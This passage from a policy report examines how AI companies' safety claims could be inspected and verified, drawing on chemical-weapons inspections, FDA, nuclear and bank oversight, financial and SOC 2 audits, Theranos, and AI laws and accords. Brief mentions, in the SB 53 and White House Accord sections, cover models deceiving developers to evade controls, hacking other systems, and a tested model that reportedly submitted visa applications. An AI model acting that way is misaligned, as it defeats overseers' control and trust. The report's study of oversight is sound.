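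A country that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern in another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to hide a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they think will work, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

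In a challenge inspection, five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' first look inside the site. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then dispute where the site's boundary lies. Access may take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. During the wait, inspectors watch the vehicles leaving the site and can take air and soil samples outside the fence. The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if the host country agrees.

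The inspected country sees a draft of the inspection report and can ask the OPCW to keep confidential information out of it. The OPCW should agree where possible, but it makes the decision. The report must assess how much access the inspectors got and whether it was enough. METR could similarly tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic decided what to remove.

### How often inspectors have used these powers

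As of July 2025, no country had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No country had requested the convention's formal investigation of an alleged chemical attack either. Members have instead asked for missions designed for each case, in places such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK used a milder power by formally requesting clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

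The strictest version of managed access has been practiced in exercises but never used in a real dispute, so nobody knows how a government would behave if a hostile inspection team sought entry.

Routine inspections are much more common. The table uses figures from OPCW (2025). The last column is the average time between visits if the 2024 rate continued.

| Type of inspection | Number in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites | Average gap between visits |
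|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals (the most dangerous) | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 chemicals (made in large amounts for industry) | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
| Old, abandoned or destroyed weapons and related sites | 29 | – | – |
| Challenge inspections | 0 | – | – |

The OPCW had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). Adding the later yearly totals gives more than 4,600 by the end of 2024. This is good evidence that commercial companies can tolerate inspections, though many plants will rarely be inspected. Inspectors also seldom take samples, which is their most revealing tool. They did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

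Much of the work is checking paperwork. In 108 of those 200 inspections, the team recommended that the country add information to its declarations. The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries report about the same shipments. Of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, the two countries' reports didn't match for 567. An inspector could likewise compare a chip maker's sales with a data centre's purchases, but should expect many mismatches with innocent explanations.

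The OPCW can keep information confidential. Its public report counts eight countries that have declared chemical weapons but names only seven, because the eighth asked not to be named.

The OPCW depends heavily on the governments it inspects, however. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, it has to send members the name and nationality of each proposed inspector, and they tell it whom they accept. Its money also comes from members rather than companies, so it can run short when they don't pay. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December.

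### Why the biological weapons talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. For six and a half years, about 55 countries negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspicious ones. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of them backed the chairman's draft in July 2001 as the basis for a deal. The United States rejected it on 25 July, which blocked the draft because the group worked by consensus.

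The United States opposed the draft Biological Weapons Protocol partly to protect commercial secrets. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a visitor could learn a company's expected sales from its plant's capacity, and its methods from how it arranged ordinary equipment. The draft would have let companies protect this information, but a company might have to conceal so much that a competitor or a hostile government could accuse it of hiding a weapons programme. The company could then clear its name only by revealing its secrets.

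This is a serious objection to managed access anywhere. The duty to offer other evidence is meant to address it, but that works only if the company has less sensitive evidence.

The United States also thought the inspections would not achieve their main purpose. It estimated that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant, and that the list kept changing. The draft would have covered only some relevant sites and sent visitors to only a sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley said even the most intrusive inspections possible would not have given accurate or complete information. The United States also wanted to protect its defences against biological attack, doubted the Senate would approve the text, and objected to some countries' demands to end export controls.

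In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that drug company lobbying had decided the matter. He said the United States objected less to investigating specific suspicions than to regular visits, although it didn't think this draft would make such investigations effective.

Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have collapsed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to specify permitted quantities of dangerous germs, which Ward believes would have sheltered an illegal programme. Developing countries wanted aid and easier access to technology, and under the consensus rule any of them could block a text that left these out. Pearson and his co-authors, by contrast, consider the American rejection an error. Commercial secrecy clearly helped to defeat the protocol, but better protection for secrets probably would not have saved it, because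 the United States believed that the visits would find almost nothing.

Countries are still trying to agree on verification. A working group that put the subject back on the agenda had five working days left before its mandate expired, all in December 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador who had helped to create the group, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

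Mahley's comparison of chemistry with biology is useful for AI. The chemicals needed for weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be misused. The largest AI training runs are more like chemistry because they need enormous data centres that outsiders can spot from the air, while research ideas, small experiments and stolen copies of model weights are more like biology. Inspecting the biggest data centres is therefore more likely to work than trying to inspect everything an AI company does.

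### Officials with a legal right to enter

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enter a drug factory without an invitation, at reasonable times, once they have shown their credentials and given written notice. At a prescription-drug plant they can examine records, processes and controls, but the law bars them from most financial, pricing and personnel data and some research data.

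Refusing an FDA inspection is a crime. If a drug plant delays or refuses one, the FDA can also treat its drugs as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell. Congress protected trade secrets by punishing leaks rather than by letting companies refuse entry, and an official who reveals a trade secret learned during an inspection can go to prison for up to a year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s. Its rules have long required the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes its inspection reports but withholds security details and proprietary information.

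METR's embedded team at Anthropic has similar access under an agreement with the company, whereas a nuclear plant's owner can't make Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors leave.

Inspectors based at a site can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. The damage had built up over years, while resident inspectors were working at the plant.

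Bank examiners have broad access and publish the least. Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. A bank can hand them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. The examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Because such warnings are secret, the bank's customers could not have known about them. The usual defence of this secrecy is that publishing a warning might cause a run on a bank that could still be saved. AI companies face no close equivalent of a bank run. Customers might leave a developer after a bad safety report, but the report would not by itself make the developer's models more dangerous, so the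 case for keeping the whole verdict secret is weaker.

### What an auditor's signature covers

A financial audit is a private check that the law requires of companies with publicly traded shares. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and records, keeps the working papers private, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. Investors can't conclude from it that the company is well run or that every employee is honest.

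The company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors.

Technology companies often show customers another kind of audit, SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American accountancy profession. An accounting firm examines the controls a company uses to protect a particular system. The audit always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

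SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know enough about the system to understand them, so companies usually share them with customers under a non-disclosure agreement. A company can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, that leaves out the detailed tests.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes the system to be audited and sets its boundaries. An AI developer could have an excellent report on its customer service platform while the computers that hold its unreleased models were outside the audit. Even a report that covered those computers would not show whether the controls could stop a foreign intelligence agency, or whether the models were safe. A SOC 2 report is fairly good evidence that a company follows its own security procedures, as long as the reader checks which system the report covers.

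### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, in 2003. It told the public it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. But its own device, the Edison, handled only a small share of the tests. Theranos ran most of them on machines from established manufacturers such as Siemens, and it had altered some of those machines to accept tiny samples.

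Theranos hid its use of altered machines from investors and from Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered its tests. At her trial in 2021, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, testified that the alterations were trade secrets because a large manufacturer could easily have copied them. That claim might have been valid, but the secrecy also kept Walgreens and the investors from learning that Theranos's own device wasn't running most of the tests.

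The journalist John Carreyrou describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how Theranos refused a Walgreens consultant's request to see its laboratory. A state inspector visited in late 2013 but saw only the upstairs laboratory, which held commercial machines. Theranos kept its own machines, the Edisons, in a room downstairs and had told staff not to enter or leave it during the visit.

The truth came out through former employees. Several talked to Carreyrou, who published his first article in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2015, despite the company's legal threats against some of his sources. One of them, Erika Cheung, also wrote to federal regulators, who inspected the laboratory that autumn and found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The regulators revoked its certificate in 2016, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

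The inspector in 2013 had the legal right to enter but didn't know there was another room to ask for, whereas Cheung knew what happened in it. An undeclared experiment at an AI company has no separate room for inspectors to find, so they would depend even more on staff who were free to talk to them.

### Who pays, who enters and what gets published

| Model | Who pays | Who may enter | Notice | What the public sees | If the site refuses |
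|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Member countries | OPCW inspectors, but no nationals of the accusing or accused country | At least 12 hours | Little, since the report goes to governments | Pressure from other countries, and penalties under some national laws |
| Drug plants | Taxpayers and fees on drug makers | FDA inspectors | Often none in the US | Some reports, with secrets removed | Criminal charges, and drugs it can't legally sell |
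| Nuclear plants | Mostly plant owners, through compulsory fees | NRC inspectors, some based there | None | Inspection reports, without security details or secrets | Fines, orders or loss of its licence |
| Banks | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees | Government examiners | Usually some, though examiners at the largest banks may be there all year | Formal penalties, but not ratings or reports | Fines, and prison for corruptly obstructing an examination |
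| Financial audit | The company | An accounting firm the company chose | Planned together | The accounts and the auditor's opinion | No clean opinion, which can threaten its stock-market listing |
| SOC 2 | The company | An accounting firm the company chose | Planned together | Usually nothing beyond a summary | A critical report or none, and perhaps lost customers |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on each country to make its own companies cooperate with inspections. India makes it an offence to obstruct an inspection. Its national authority, NACWC, also sends officers ahead of the OPCW team to help the factory prepare, which gives the company time to put the site in order.

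Banks and nuclear plants pay for much of their own supervision, so an inspector can be independent even when the inspected company pays. Inspectors are protected because the company can't choose who comes or stop paying after a bad report. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic lacks both protections.

### Would these rules work at an AI company?

The rules for buildings would transfer easily to data centres, where an operator could cover unusual equipment, escort the inspectors and let them pick racks at random. The rules for computers would need more work, because logging computers off protects a chemical company's unrelated secrets but would hide most of the evidence at an AI company.

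An inspector could instead write a question, such as "Did any training job use more than 50,000 chips in October?", and watch an engineer run it on the company's records. The answer would be yes or no, much like the result of a test for a banned chemical. The inspector could also choose 20 jobs at random from a complete list and read the full records, with unrelated project names covered. If the company refused to show a job, it could offer the cloud provider's bill for the same hours. These checks all depend on the list being complete, which the bills and staff interviews can help check.

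The speed at which an AI company could remove evidence is a bigger problem. A chemical plant would struggle to remove every tank and trace of a banned substance in five days, but an engineer can delete a log or move a file in seconds. The convention's inspectors watch vehicles at the exits, but they may not search people or private cars, so they could miss a hard drive in someone's pocket. They also wouldn't see a file sent over the network. An AI inspectorate would therefore need either the NRC's no-notice access or records that the company can't change undetected. For example, the company could give the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its logs every day, which would reveal any later edit but not a job that was never logged.

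Easy copying also makes a leak by an inspector more harmful. Besides on-site reading and non-disclosure agreements, Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for those members and give the auditors a summary. But if the company supplied the AI system and chose what it read, the auditors would again be relying on evidence the company had shaped.

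They also point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, security testers and firms that might buy them. The last example is especially hard for the companies to answer, since a possible buyer may well be a competitor that could use the information to improve its own products, which an auditor could not do.

AI auditors lack standards as settled as those in other fields, where chemical inspectors have a list of banned substances, drug inspectors have manufacturing rules, and accountants have accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI standards are at an early stage and worry that audits could become box-ticking. They want auditors to follow a common process but choose their own tests, and they want a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Auditors could start by checking whether companies follow their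 own safety policies, which would be useful, although a company with a weak policy could easily pass.

The shortage of skilled people may take longest to fix. The OPCW gives new inspectors 12 weeks of training, and its seven-year limit on their service has made it hard to keep the right mix of specialists. In 2024 its members let it rehire former inspectors. AI audits also seem to need more work from each person. An OPCW industry inspection in 2024 took about 11 inspector-days on average. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, with two and a half full-time staff, took nearly 140 person-days.

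Most people with the right experience work for AI companies, often for much higher pay than an inspectorate could offer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form teams with specialists from several organisations, and propose tiered certificates so that not every auditor has to be an expert in everything. A security specialist could check who had access to the weights without knowing how to train a model. Someone on the team would still have to recognise a misleading experiment, and few people outside the companies can do that for the newest models.

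One proposal for publishing inspection reports falls between the bank and nuclear models. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Board members who had read it could not later claim they were unaware of its warnings.

A company could still turn the auditors away unless the law gave them a right to enter. Brundage and colleagues would discourage companies from refusing in other ways, such as having governments require an audit before they buy an AI system for health care or defence.

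## What can the law make AI companies show?

The main laws on advanced AI deal mostly with documents and have little to do with site visits. Developers must publish some documents and give others only to a regulator. Trade secrecy gives a company little excuse to withhold documents from a regulator that will keep them confidential. But when only the regulator sees the evidence, everyone else has to trust its judgement.

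The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What the company must show | Who sees it | What it may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, serious incidents, and the model itself on request | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary of the training data | No trade-secret exemption for the AI Office; detail may be left out of the public summary |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, and incidents | The public sees the first two, and a state agency gets the rest | Trade secrets and security details in published documents |
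| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | The public | No express trade-secret exemption, but the summary can be high-level |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and incidents | The public sees the framework, and a state office gets the incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Whether safety controls work | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | Whatever the company and auditor agree |
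| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors | The public | Some contract terms |

### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documents and give them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. These documents cover the model's size, the origin of its training data, and the compute and time used to train it. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

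The AI Office can therefore simply ask how much compute went into a particular model, but the public has no right to the answer.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand these documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer is complying. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model, through an API or by other technical means "including source code". The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access, which private evaluators have to negotiate for. Neither article mentions entering a company's offices or data centres.

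Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving incorrect or misleading answers. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, so misleading the AI Office is much riskier than exaggerating in a blog post.

Article 78, on confidentiality, requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for what they strictly need. A company can therefore argue that a request is too broad, but it can't refuse just because the answer is a trade secret.

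The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce those risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

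The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe enough. It also doesn't need them if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could rely on the second exception often.

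In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI amendments would mainly give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring. The package did not propose removing the AI Office's powers to request documents and test models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish more safety information. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

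A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR had to negotiate for the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, whereas SB 53 requires a similar notice. But the rule covers only documents that the law requires companies to publish, so it would not have covered METR's November assessment.

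SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research would be hard to challenge under this rule, because it matched the company's central estimate. An invented test result would be easier to challenge. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

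The rest goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. Starting in 2027, the agency must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

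SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The law probably would not have required Anthropic to report this unless the model had deceived the company in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

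New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, but the New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. They must name the sources or owners of their datasets and say roughly how much data they used, when they collected it and whether it includes copyrighted work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its Grok model on their drawings. The summary might point to a dataset and when xAI collected it, but the law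 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish the secret takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

The property argument has some support in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the EPA secret data about its pesticides. The Court ruled that publishing the data could be a taking if the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not if the law already allowed publication. California never promised to keep xAI's data sources secret, and xAI knew about the disclosure rule when it collected any data after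 the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Its argument is stronger for the data it chose before then.

The free-speech argument depends on what kind of speech the law requires. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Musk's social media company, against another California law, which made platforms explain how they defined terms such as hate speech. Those definitions involve contested opinions. A dataset's name and collection date are facts, and courts usually give governments more room to require facts from businesses.

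In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block AB 2013 while the case continues. A major weakness in xAI's argument was that it explained why datasets in general can be valuable but didn't show that its own were unusual. xAI appealed. California defended the refusal by arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Popular AI reported that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

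The dispute is over making the summaries public. If AB 2013 had instead required companies to send them to a state office in confidence, xAI's property claim would be much weaker, but the illustrator would learn nothing from them.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company should have four layers of control:

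1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

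The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it plans to put the controls in place. The companies will have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day.

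Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an auditor hired in December could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit. Anthropic may already meet the deadline for hiring one, since it chose Accenture's Faculty in September.

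The Accord doesn't list the records an auditor may see or require anyone to publish the findings. It says the four layers should give the public confidence, but the auditor's report goes to the board, so the public may learn only that an audit took place unless the company chooses to publish more. The audits could be useful even if their findings stay secret, because a board committee that has read a bad report can still force changes.

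Two people who run or work for audit firms have called for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might review controls that it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that favour established auditors. The criticism is still sound, because a company that can choose any auditor, set the scope and keep the report private has little reason to pay for a demanding auditor.

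The government also wants companies to report incidents. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

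### Government tests and bills in Congress

A separate executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing of models before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The government can't block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

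Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the testing framework includes confidentiality terms. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needs to see all of it while writing AI laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government's role.

Proposals in the U.S. Congress range from voluntary standards to compulsory access. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would create standards and tools for evaluating AI, which could give auditors firmer criteria to test against. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, opens with a title on governing frontier AI.

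A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go much further. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The bill would give the government more access than METR has had at any AI company. Unless officials tested the models on the companies' own computers, it could also put several developers' weights in one place, which would attract spies.

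Unless Congress passes them first, bills introduced in the current session lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027.

### Britain's proposed compact

The UK has no dedicated AI law, so officials and MPs often have to ask for information, as the committee that wanted METR's full report did. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to promote the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

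Independent checks under the compact could mean anything from a government inspectorate to auditors whom the companies choose and pay. To be stronger than the White House Accord, the compact would need to settle who chooses the checkers, what they can see and who reads their reports. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British inspectors probably won't have a legal right to check companies for some time.

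### Employees who report a problem

An employee may already know what an inspector would spend weeks looking for. The main legal risk in disclosing it is that evidence of wrongdoing often contains trade secrets.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Other US rules forbid companies from using non-disclosure agreements to stop people talking to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets.

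These protections help only if someone may have broken a law, and many worrying decisions at an AI company would be legal. SB 53 narrows this gap by forbidding misleading safety statements, so an employee who knows that a published statement is false can now report it as a violation. It also narrows it by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers lawbreaking and unsafe workplaces.

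SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Someone who distrusts the company can go to the attorney general or a federal authority.

None of these American rules clearly protects an employee who takes a company's secrets to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect a person who goes public if officials have failed to act in time or if the danger is imminent.

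Companies can still use money to discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. The threat may have kept some people quiet, even about matters they had a legal right to report.

### What a company tells investors

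A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement.

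That defence gives the banks and their lawyers a reason to ask for evidence before the sale. They may see confidential internal records that the public never will. But they are looking for anything that could lead to a lawsuit, and most are not qualified to judge whether a safety test was any good.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a 2026 filing that its models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic has the records to calculate this figure, so a court could check it if investors sued. Liability makes the company less likely to invent the figure, but it may still be a poor measure of research speed, because a model can write a lot of code that matters very little.

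Anthropic's 10 November statement that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress is harder to test, because it rested partly on forecasts. Public companies normally get some legal protection for forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover a first sale of shares. Even so, a wrong forecast isn't necessarily misleading. Investors would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe its forecast or left out facts that undermined it.

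Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Investors could sue over a false total, so it is stronger evidence than a figure in a press release. But an outsider can't convert the total into a number of chips without knowing the prices, and the company may be allowed to redact those from its published contracts, though the SEC can ask for the full contracts.

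Securities law also leaves out a lot that matters for safety. It requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a weakness in a model's safeguards might not qualify if it was unlikely to affect the business. Large companies such as Google can disclose less about a single model, because its problems may make little difference to their total profits.

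## When does secrecy cost more than it protects?

A law can give inspectors the right to see a company's records, but someone still has to decide how many they should see. Governments have faced a similar problem in arms control, where evidence that a country is complying with a treaty can also help its enemies.

### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman asked why countries keep building weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. A common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that countries often refuse the inspections that could prove their honesty because inspectors learn more than they came to check. A team looking for banned weapons at a military base may also find out how to attack the base.

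A deal has to meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that it isn't worth trying. The second, the security requirement, is that inspectors must not learn so much that their own side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal will work.

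Coe and Vaynman express the transparency requirement as a formula. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a country won't cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. A country that succeeds or gets caught loses *S*, the extra value the deal creates. *G* is what the country would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. If λ is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting an effort. If λ rises to 15%, they need 76%, so a country that can cheat faster has to accept closer inspection.

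Inspectors have to look more closely if the banned item is small, could be made at many sites, or resembles something the deal allows. Inspections are more dangerous to a country when it keeps other secrets at the same site. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material involves a few large, slow plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons might require inspections of many military bases.

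Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the building of their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. They failed to agree on land and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the world, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore only weak evidence of guilt, though other people may give it more weight.

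### How far the comparison goes

Large data centres, like warships, are few, slow to build and visible from the air, so outsiders can estimate their size without the owner's help. Checking a claim about the pace of research is more like checking compliance with a ban on making weapons from nuclear material. The work can be small and quick, it looks like other work the company is allowed to do, and the records that would prove the claim would also reveal the company's methods.

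But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the side that inspects could itself exploit what it learns. METR doesn't build AI models to compete with Anthropic's, so a rival would benefit only if METR leaked something. Anthropic could also sue an evaluator for breaching confidentiality, whereas Iraq had no court that could reliably restrain the United States. And legislators can order a company to accept inspectors, which is much harder to do to a country.

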